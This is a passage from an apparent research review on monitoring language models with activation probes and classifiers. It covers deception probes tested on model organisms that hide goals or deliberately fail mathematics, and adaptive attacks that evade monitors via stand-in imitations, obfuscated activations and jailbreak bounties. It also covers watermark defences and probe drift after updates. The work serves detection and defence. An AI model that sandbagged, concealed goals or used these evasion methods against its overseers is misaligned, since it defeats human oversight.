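Probes also have trouble with lies that come from fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on their model organisms. One followed the instruction-pair recipe, and the other, a follow-up probe, used the activations at the model's yes or no when asked whether it had just lied. The instruction-pair probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the organisms' lies, but its AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. It therefore still picked up some signal, but its threshold was no longer suitable. The follow-up probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Fine-tuning seems to have caused this decline, because the follow-up probe had scored 0.85 on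 a model that was only prompted to hide the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe was already at chance on that prompted model.

### The FIBS training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether much more training data and larger probes would help. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and half of the conversations contain a knowing falsehood. About three quarters come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Each of the two answers can be honest or deceptive, and the label depends only on the second, so a probe can't succeed by checking whether there was a lie earlier in the conversation.

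Most of the rest are lies and honest answers that various models produced in deception games, under pressure, or after playing a disreputable character. The researchers balanced the labels and controlled for length and number of messages. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Nearly all the conversations are artificial, and only 5.5% include written reasoning.

### A probe that covers layers and tokens

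The axial probe in the FIBS study is a small transformer that combines evidence across both layers and tokens. It is trained on activations while the monitored model stays frozen. A linear probe on one layer can't combine evidence across layers, and most attention probes combine it only across tokens.

The probe takes activations from six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, for every token in the last user message and the reply. It reduces each activation vector to 256 numbers and adds a learned vector that identifies the layer. The result is a grid with one row per layer and one column per token, plus an extra row to collect a summary.

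Four blocks then process the grid. In each block, attention first runs along the tokens, so every position can use information from earlier positions in the same row. It then runs across the rows at each token. After the last block, the probe computes its score from the summary row at the final token. Information from an early token in one layer can therefore affect how the probe processes a later token in another layer.

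Separating the two steps saves computation. With T tokens and L layers, letting every position attend to every other takes about (LT)² comparisons per block. Attending along tokens and then across layers takes

L·T² + T·L²

For 500 tokens and six layers, the axial probe makes about 1.5 million comparisons instead of 9 million. On Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model in the study, it has 7.3 million parameters. The linear alternative, which averages the scores of six probes, one per layer, has 24,582.

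During testing, the researchers usually add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the answer themselves. They run the probe once with "No." and once with "Yes." and use the difference:

score = probe(answer that would be a lie) − probe(truthful answer)

Here the two labels assume that the model has misbehaved. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

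### Sabotage by agents

In the main test, agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. A monitor had to distinguish steps after the sabotage began from earlier steps and from honest runs. The strongest probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, two collections of such tasks. The strongest monitors that read the agent's actions as text reached 97.7% and 97.6%.

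The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. This probe has a smaller design than the axial one and measures how activations vary together over the tokens.

The comparison may favor the probes. The text monitors were not given the agent's reasoning or system prompt, but a system prompt can influence the activations a probe uses. The thresholds also came from the test data. The paper's detailed results include an exception to its summary claim that probes beat every text monitor. With Kimi K3 as the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught the most sabotage steps on SHADE-Arena at the 1% setting, if its refusals to answer count as alarms.

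The larger probes had a much clearer advantage on familiar data than on sabotage. On FIBS conversations held out of training, the axial probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on Qwen3.5-397B, compared with an average of 0.925 for the single-layer linear probes. On SHADE-Arena, all four probe designs were within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the axial probe reached 0.98 and the averaged linear probes 0.89. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, however, the linear probes had the highest recall at the 1% setting.

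### Lies that the text does not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on introspective falsehoods. All four designs reached an AUROC of at least 98% on political censorship for every model except the smallest. The axial probe reached 99.5% on the two identically worded denials of a hidden goal.

They then asked eight model organisms, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, about goals the organisms had and goals they didn't have. The AUROC was above 90% on five, 81% and 83% on the two that hide the user's gender, and 63% on one that deliberately fails at mathematics. The two studies differ in training data, probes, questions and selection of answers, so the improvement over the earlier results has no single clear cause.

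A simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. This method's median AUROC over the eight organisms was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the axial probe. A builder should therefore run this check before training a probe with millions of parameters.

One model organism secretly promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only to users whom the system prompt identified as business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to these users, at a 2% false positive rate, but only 2% of its false denials to other users. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it isn't acting on it. If so, an audit that never creates the situation in which the model acts on the goal would miss it, however good the probe is.

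### A perfect score that came from fine-tuning

Model organisms can also mislead researchers because fine-tuning leaves traces unrelated to deception. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a 3-billion-parameter model to fail mathematics problems whenever the prompt mentioned an audit. A probe separated this model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000.

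The researchers then applied the probe to two models that had gone through similar LoRA training without learning to fail. It flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of their examples, so it had detected fine-tuning.

Using a harmlessly fine-tuned model as the negative example does not reliably solve this problem. One such control was trained on the same prompts as the sandbagging model, but with only correct answers. A probe trained on this pair again reached 1.000, with false positive rates of 0% to 1.5%. But when the researchers retrained both models with new random seeds, the same probe scored 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489 on three new pairs. On the first two, it mostly ranked the harmless model as more suspicious.

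Training on several pairs helped only a little. Soopal and colleagues trained probes on four pairs and tested them on a fifth, holding out each pair in turn. They had decided beforehand that the probes should reach an AUROC of 0.9 with at most 10% false positives on at least four of the five pairs. The probes met this target on one pair, or on two when the negatives included three kinds of harmless fine-tuning. In one of the five runs, the model had not properly learned to fail, but without that run the probes would still have succeeded on at most two of four.

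Comparing lies and honest answers from the same fine-tuned model avoids this problem, because the same training produced both. Hollinsworth and colleagues do this by asking each organism about its own goal and about goals it doesn't have.

### One detector or many

Natarajan and colleagues argue that no single probe can cover all deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

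| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

The last row overstates what an operator could achieve, because the highest of 16 scores is partly due to luck. To check this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so a large part of the difference between probes is real. Knowing the type of deception in advance helped less reliably. On artificial test sets for each type, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases and was among the best three in only 8. Many of the 16 probes gave similar scores, and they fell into only four groups.

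*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model. The method trains a probe to detect deception, removes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats both steps until new probes stop working. The directions could correspond to different kinds of deception, but the model could also be storing the same information redundantly.

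Other results suggest a large common component. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one family of models and one way of eliciting lies had a mean AUROC of 0.821 on other families and another kind of prompt. A probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 in four other languages. But tests that controlled for answer length gave mixed results, so part of the transfer between model families may come from a shortcut.

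These findings are compatible. Luikham's cosines of about 0.5 would be expected if different kinds of lie share a component and also have features of their own. A probe trained on one narrow kind will learn both the shared component and the specific features, and fail when the specific features change. FIBS shows that one probe trained on many kinds can work on agents, censorship and most hidden goals, which is evidence against needing a separate detector for each type. An operator with one main concern, such as concealed capabilities, may still gain from adding matching training examples.

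### Better probes, better data or retrained weights

The evidence is strongest for using more training data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on samples of FIBS ranging from about 3,000 to 153,000 conversations, performance on sabotage was still improving at the largest size. More varied data does not always improve performance. When Cooney and colleagues replaced their two standard instructions with the more varied ones from Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

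A more expressive probe helps with some models, such as Kimi K3, but it can't make up for poor training examples. Cooney and colleagues also considered small neural networks when they tuned their probes, but the probes they chose still failed on the organisms. In the sandbagging study, the probe already scored perfectly on its training run, so a larger one could not have done better there.

It is unknown whether retraining weights would help, because none of these studies fine-tunes a model as a lie detector and compares it fairly with a probe trained on the same examples. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tune models to answer honestly, which changes the answers but doesn't produce a detector. Cooney and colleagues suggest training a model to confess when asked whether it lied, but leave this for future work. The closest evidence is the gain from LoRA in detecting hallucinations, which are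 not necessarily lies.

The location of the monitor's weights would matter a great deal in such a comparison, because a separate network that receives only text can learn to recognize contextual falsehoods but not introspective ones. LoRA weights inside the monitored model have access to the information needed to recognize introspective falsehoods, but they could also change the belief the monitor is supposed to detect.

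A fair test could train a linear probe, an axial probe and a LoRA detector on the same FIBS conversations, tuning the learning rate separately for each. It would then compare their recall at a fixed false positive rate, using lies and honest denials from the same models. Those models would include organisms from new training runs and harmlessly fine-tuned controls.

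## Testing the monitor against attackers

A new monitor can do well on every held-out dataset and still fail quickly once someone attacks it, because those datasets were collected without that monitor in mind.

### Old attacks and adaptive attacks

Many robustness tests use a fixed set of attack prompts that people or programs wrote earlier to get past other systems. The jailbreak scores in the Ettin study come from such a set. These tests need little compute and anyone can repeat them exactly, so they are a good way to notice when a new version of a monitor is worse than the previous one.

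*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev et al., 2026) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker runs candidate prompts through some version of the monitor and uses its scores or verdicts to choose among them. Reworking a prompt because the language model refused it doesn't count, since the refusal gives the attacker no information about the monitor.

A monitor's results on old attacks poorly predict how it will do against adaptive ones. A fixed test set contains attacks that worked against some earlier defense. If the new monitor relies on different cues, it may catch those attacks easily, and the set will lack attacks that exploit the new monitor's weaknesses because nobody had a reason to write them.

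Recall is also an average, while an attacker needs only an exception. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of a fixed set. If new attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through would be

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Real attempts aren't independent. Variations on a bad idea tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, but an attacker with feedback can build on near misses, which raises it. An operator who suspends accounts after a few flagged attempts also limits how long an attacker can keep trying.

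### What the attacker can observe

| Access to the monitor | What the attacker can learn | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | How a similar monitor, trained by the attacker, would react | Monitors that alert reviewers silently |
| Verdicts | Whether the monitor flagged an attempt | Monitors that visibly block answers |
| Scores | Whether a change brought an attempt closer to the threshold | Services that return a probability |
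| Weights | Exactly how the score depends on the input | Published safety classifiers |

Operators partly control how much an attacker can learn about the monitor's verdicts. Blocking an answer prevents harm immediately, but it also shows the user the verdict. Operators can hide the verdict by silently alerting a reviewer instead, but then the user still receives the answer.

An attacker can sometimes find a monitor's weaknesses from its verdicts alone. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), an off-the-shelf language model proposed inputs for the high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues, received feedback on whether each one had succeeded and a brief reason, and tried again. Without any training or access to the probe's weights, the model found both false alarms and misses that followed recognizable patterns.

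*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2026) shows that attackers with access to the weights could reduce the recall of harmfulness probes from 100% to 0%, although some probe designs were more robust than others.

Testers should have more access than an operator expects attackers to have, because weights can leak and attackers can build a close imitation of a monitor. Anthropic gave government testers in the United States and Britain prototypes of its safeguards before release, and versions of its models with different levels of protection. It reports that this access led to more sophisticated discoveries.

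### How Anthropic trained a probe for live answers

In a January 2026 study, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They compared a probe with fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of attacks, then paid people to attack a production system that contains a probe. The attacks were attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's first system of this kind had separate classifiers for prompts and answers, and it increased computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic says participants in a public bounty program found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. The newer systems use exchange classifiers, which judge an answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own.

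The probe scores every token while the model writes. It joins the activations from all layers into one long vector h_t and computes z_t = w·h_t + b. During training, it averages this score over the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) Σ_(k=0..M−1) z_(t−k)

With M = 16, this guards against single odd tokens, as the rolling window in the Gemini study does. When the monitor is in use, the moving average described earlier replaces the window because it stores only one number.

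Each training exchange has a single label, which creates a problem for a monitor that scores every token. Take two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. An ordinary loss pushes the probe's output for the opening toward 0.5, because half of its examples have the label "harmful". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight the cross-entropy loss CE at each position by the score there:

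loss = Σ_t a_t·CE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate.

Suppose the smoothed scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 3. If the exchange is harmful, the ordinary average loss is 2.05, and nearly all of it penalizes the monitor for correctly giving the opening low scores. The weighted loss is 0.06, because the last position gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmless, the ordinary loss is 1.05 and the weighted loss is 3.03. The weighting almost triples the penalty for the false alarm at the end, which suits a monitor that stops the answer the first time its score is too high.

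Both changes helped, and they worked best together. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse, as did probes that used fewer layers. Using more than about a quarter of the training data made no difference.

### The probe and two fine-tuned classifiers

The fixed test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The test compared the probe, which used Claude Sonnet 4's activations, with two classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third as large. Each monitor's threshold was set so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

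The probe beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one. About 1.4% of attacks against it succeeded, meaning the answer was harmful and the probe never flagged it. The true rate may be higher, because an attack counted as a failure if the probe flagged the answer at any point, even after part of the harmful content had been written.

However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. As with Tsatsos's probes, this doesn't show up in tests on ordinary conversations. An operator with many scientific users would have to raise the probe's threshold and miss more attacks, which could make it perform worse than the smaller classifier.

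The fixed set may also have favored the probe. In Anthropic's earlier bounty programs, people attacked fine-tuned classifiers that read text. If the 7,000 exchanges came from similar programs, they would contain more prompts that exploit those classifiers' weaknesses than a probe's.

The probe again needs far less compute. In the researchers' example, it uses 377,000 operations per token on a 46-layer model, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

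### Why averaging the two helped

Two monitors with equal recall can miss different attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how the monitors ranked the attack attempts, using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger classifier than between the two fine-tuned classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data.

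Lower agreement makes averaging more useful. If the errors in two scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average is

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

At a correlation of 0.9, averaging leaves 95% of the variance, and at 0.5 it leaves 75%.

In the test, averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either monitor alone. Averaging the two fine-tuned classifiers helped only modestly and took more compute. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test attacks themselves, which inflates the results. For the probe and the larger classifier, equal weights did nearly as well, so the choice of weights explains little of that gain.

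They also used the probe to decide which exchanges the larger classifier should see. On these attacks, this cascade was more robust than running the classifier on every exchange, and it used a hundredth of the computation. The classifier accounts for nearly all of that computation, so it must have run on only about 1% of exchanges.

An attacker with feedback can search directly for prompts that lower the average, so the benefit might shrink under an adaptive attack. The fixed test can't measure how much it would shrink.

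Anthropic has since added another layer, which uses a short instruction after each answer to have the model assess the conversation it has just had. This requires no separately trained monitor. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, at a 1% false positive rate. Since June 2026, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But the 78% measures agreement with another monitor, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss. A conversation that misleads the model into helping might also mislead it during the assessment.

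### Attacks on the production system

In the production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 watches every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score is

z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

During a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, so fewer than one in a hundred forwarded exchanges were flagged. The probe's score also counts after forwarding, because a low score lowers the formula's total.

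Anthropic then offered people up to $35,000 to break the system. Participants had to find one strategy that made the model answer eight dangerous questions. Anthropic counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. It ran similar programs for three earlier designs.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Relative computation | Live traffic refused |
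|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two fine-tuned classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. They found one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work, but no strategy that got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

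Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call this system the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to support the ranking. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it had the same rate as the cascade without a probe, they would find 1.7 on average, and one or none almost half the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which overstates the evidence for the ranking.

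The researchers also note that the earliest discovery took longer than for any other system. But there was only one discovery, so its time of 30 hours is also the average, which is less than the 33-hour average for the cascade without a probe. The programs also differed because, for the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with grading criteria, and changed the rewards. The model behind the classifiers changed too.

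The evidence that the production system saves computation is stronger. It uses about an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe, and there is no sign that it is easier to break.

None of this measures the probe's robustness on its own, because people attacked the probe, the classifier and the model's own training together. A failed attempt doesn't show which of them stopped it. To measure the probe's contribution, Anthropic would have had to run the same program against the system without the probe and against the probe alone.

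### Automated attackers and missing coverage

The results also depend on who is attacking. For the cascade without a probe, participants in the bounty program found no strategy that got all eight questions answered in the required detail. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

By October 2026, Anthropic had automated much of this work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* compares the automated system with the best human submissions on eight bounty challenges, each run against three generations of Anthropic's production classifiers for biological weapons. The system won in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programs had stayed open for weeks or months.

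Anthropic calls the system Anvil. *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that people in one of the bounty programs spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours looking for ways past the classifiers. They found a serious one for only one of eight questions, and weaker ones for three others. Those results alone would have made the classifiers look much safer than they were. The 1,736 hours spent on the January system therefore show how it held up against those participants, and an automated attacker could get a different result.

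Counts of vulnerabilities are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic notes that jailbreaks range from minor to very dangerous and that there is no agreed scale for their severity. Until there is one, testers can at least report how many questions an attack gets the model to answer and how detailed those answers are compared with an unprotected model's.

A robust monitor gives no protection where it isn't running. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the service end to end. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a group of contractors used models without the biological-weapons classifiers for 11 months.

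### Are probes harder to fool than text classifiers?

*Activation Monitoring*, an early workshop paper from 2024, reports that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and more robust at every level of attacker access. It also found that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, which fits Anthropic's later results on averaging.

In 2026, Aremu and colleagues got a less favorable result for probes. They attacked four monitors for Qwen2.5-7B with the same automated search for prompts. In one version, the search had no feedback from any monitor. In the other, the attacker prepared prompts using a stand-in for the monitor, then tried them on the real one. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate.

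| Monitor | Search without a monitor | Search with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, reads text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, reads text | 88% | 79% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The probe did better than the text classifiers against the search that used no monitor, but worse against the search that used a stand-in for the monitor. Aremu and colleagues explain that any newly trained probe finds nearly the same direction in the activations, so an attacker who can run the model can build a close imitation of the probe. The attacker loses this advantage if the model's weights are secret.

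But the attacker didn't try equally hard against each monitor. It used another probe trained for the same purpose as a stand-in for the probe, but only a smaller version of Qwen3Guard as a stand-in for both text classifiers, even though anyone can download the two classifiers themselves. An attacker with an exact copy could check every prompt in advance, and Aremu and colleagues say that any prompt that evaded the copy would then also evade the monitor. The results therefore don't establish that text classifiers are harder to fool than probes.

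### Hiding a secret direction in the activations

The activation watermark in the table is Aremu and colleagues' own defense. It aims to make imitation useless by basing the monitor on a secret.

The operator draws a random direction w from a secret key and fine-tunes the monitored model so that its activations h point toward w when it writes something harmful and away from w when it doesn't. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps its answers close to the original model's. To monitor an answer, the operator computes the cosine

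h·w / (|h||w|)

for each token and averages the results, giving later tokens more weight.

An attacker who knows the method but not the key can train an imitation with a different key. Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so an answer that avoids one needn't avoid the other. Prompts that always got past the imitation got past monitors with other keys 24% to 59% of the time, averaging 37%. Searching against four imitations at once didn't help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded all four, and 6 of those (38%) evaded a fifth monitor.

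The watermark is harder to evade than the other monitors, but by a smaller margin than Aremu and colleagues conclude. They report that it more than halves the evasion rate of the next-best monitor under adaptive attack, from 79% to 37%. However, an attacker who knows about the watermark can still use the search without a monitor, which evaded it 68% of the time. Under the more successful of the two attacks on each monitor, the miss rates are 68% for the watermark and 88% to 93% for the others. A 68% miss rate is too high for the watermark to work alone.

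The watermark also requires fine-tuning the monitored model, while the probe leaves it frozen. The fine-tuning could make harmful answers easier to detect even without a secret key. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the key's effect, as Aremu and colleagues say it does, even though they used the same examples and layers for both methods. A fair control would fine-tune the model in the same way with a direction the attacker knows. The result does count against a general rule that changing more weights makes a monitor easier to fool.

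The fine-tuning lowered scores on most of seven standard tests. The largest loss was 2.2 percentage points, on programming. Aremu and colleagues didn't test attackers who can query the deployed monitor. Blocking flagged answers would give attackers that access, so the results apply best to silent monitoring.

### Monitoring the start of the answer

A probe that scores only the prompt can miss an attack whose effect shows once the model begins to answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes response-time probing, in which a linear probe scores the activations at the answer's first few tokens and the system stops the answer if the score is too high.

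In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. These include its results against attacks designed with knowledge of the probe, so no adaptive test currently supports response-time probing.

Mitra maintains the theoretical argument that a monitor checking whether one layer's activations resemble harmless ones will miss any attack that makes them look harmless. This is true almost by definition, both during the answer and before it. But the argument doesn't establish how hard such attacks are to find, which an operator needs to know. Anthropic's production probe provides stronger support for monitoring answers, since it scores them throughout.

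### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have attacked a frozen probe, a LoRA monitor and a fully fine-tuned monitor with equal effort. Anthropic's test on old attacks compares a probe on a large model with classifiers made from smaller models, and its bounty programs tested whole systems. The attacker in the Gemini study attacked only monitors with frozen weights. The effect of adaptation on robustness to adaptive attacks is therefore unmeasured.

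The experiment would need four monitors built from one language model: a linear probe, a branch with one retrained layer, a copy adapted with LoRA and a fully fine-tuned copy. All four would start from the same computation on the same text, so they would not differ in model size or access to information. They would also share training examples, labels and the rule for combining tokens. Each monitor's learning rate would be tuned separately, and each would be trained at least five times.

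The testers would set every threshold to flag 0.1% of the same ordinary traffic and separately report false alarms on harmless scientific questions. They would also measure recall on a fixed set of old attacks. Without that baseline, a monitor that was less accurate from the start would appear less robust.

The same automated attacker would then try to evade each monitor at all four levels of access. One comparison would give it the same number of attempts per task, and another the same amount of computation, because querying a fully fine-tuned copy takes far more computation than querying a probe. Human experts with equal hours could check whether the automated attacker missed anything. An attempt would succeed only if the model's answer was harmful in substance and the monitor didn't flag it. The attacker should also be allowed to use non-adaptive attacks, so that extra knowledge can never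 make its best result worse.

Testers should count results by task rather than by attempt, because attempts on one task build on each other. They would need about 80 tasks per monitor, or fewer if they compare results task by task, to have an 80% chance of telling a monitor that fails on 20% of tasks from one that fails on 40%. They should also plot the share of tasks on which each monitor fails against the number of attempts the attacker gets. Two monitors can have the same failure rate after 10,000 attempts even though one took a hundred times as many attempts to break, and that difference matters to an operator who can suspend accounts.

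Finally, the testers should try the successful attacks on monitors of the same type from other training runs. If the attacks transfer well between probes but poorly between fully fine-tuned copies, operators could gain some protection by retraining the copies regularly and keeping the weights secret. If the attacks transfer as well between copies as between probes, retraining on the same data would give little protection, and operators would have to add the attacks to the training set.

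## Keeping the monitor valid when the monitored model changes

Developers often fine-tune and replace language models, and a monitor built for one version may not work on the next. Most changes are ordinary updates unrelated to the monitor, but a developer can also use the monitor's score in training, so that the model learns from what the monitor flags. A model may also conceal its internal state.

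| Change | Frozen probe | Branch | Separate network that reads text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | The activations shift under fixed weights | The shared lower layers change its input | Its score for a given text stays the same, but the model may write differently |
| Training on the monitor's score | The activations may move past the threshold while the behavior continues | Same risk | The model may learn wording that scores low |
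| Concealment | The score may fall while the behavior continues | Same risk | It works only if the text shows the misbehavior |

The entries for branches are based on their design, not on measurements. An update to the layers that a branch shares with the monitored model affects the branch much as it would affect a probe. The operator can protect the branch by keeping a copy of the old lower layers and running the new model's text through them, but the branch then becomes a separate network and requires as much compute as one.

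### How an update moves the false positive rate

After a model is updated, a probe can rank prompts as well as before and still flag far too many of them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognize harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the model's successor, in 18 tests across 16 updates of public models.

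The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, when the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so an operator who checked only recall would have thought the probe had improved. Both rates fell between two later versions of the same model, with the probe flagging almost no harmless prompts and recall dropping from 73.8% to 36.5%.

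AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if an update raises every score equally, but a fixed threshold then flags more harmless prompts. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. The same threshold flags 3.4% if an update raises every score by 0.5, and 9.2% if the update raises every score by 1.

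Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine tests that mostly compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The other nine tests mostly compared successive versions of chat models, which is closer to what operators of deployed services face, and only three of them crossed the limits. But Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format and some of the data between the groups, so they can't attribute the difference to the kind of update. In a separate experiment with LoRA, fine-tuning for safety changed the false positive rate more than general fine-tuning of the same length did.

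As a simple repair, the operator can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. In the nine tests of the first group, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target, without any new labels. A more elaborate repair, which maps the new model's activations to those the old model would have produced, preserved AUROC but did not keep the threshold valid. With one version of the mapping, the false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests.

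A new threshold can't restore information that the probe no longer picks up. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested frozen probes after models were fine-tuned on a small number of harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, with separate prompts for training, calibration and testing, the probes' accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 84.8% with the old threshold and from 59.5% to 85.0% with a threshold recalibrated on harmless prompts. The operator therefore has to measure recall again after correcting the false positive rate.

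### Old and refitted probes after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested whether harmfulness probes still work after such training. They trained linear probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. They made 120 of these with LoRA on five harmless datasets and 18 with full fine-tuning. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

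The researchers placed probes at two tokens. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that the serving software adds after the request to start the model's turn. They measured the distance between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests,

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

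and divided the value after fine-tuning by the value before. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the two classes as well as it did originally. The table gives medians.

| Probe | Refusal weakened (84 models) | Refusal kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe, end of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Refitted probe, end of request | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Old probe, end of template | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted probe, end of template | 0.67 | 0.95 |

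The old probes needed no repair when they were applied at the end of the request. Their AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, and at the old threshold they missed at most 3% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. At the end of the template, the old probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in those models, although their AUROC was still at least 0.981. Refitting the probes at the end of the template recovered part of the lost separation, so fine-tuning had partly moved the information the probes use and partly weakened it.

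Full fine-tuning damaged the probes no more than LoRA did at the end of the request, but somewhat more at the end of the template. There, on the three datasets used with both methods, probes on Llama-3.1-8B kept 27% to 34% of their separation after LoRA and 23% to 26% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had also weakened refusals more, and across all 138 models the loss of separation at this token closely followed the change in behavior. How much the model's behavior changes may therefore matter more at this token than how many weights are trained.

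The end of the template is sometimes a better place for a probe than the end of the request. In the original models, probes at the end of the template flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests from sources absent from their training data, while probes at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51%. However, the template probes also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, compared with 1% to 6% for the request probes. Cao and colleagues conclude that the end of the template reflects the model's inclination to refuse, while the end of the request reflects what the user is asking for.

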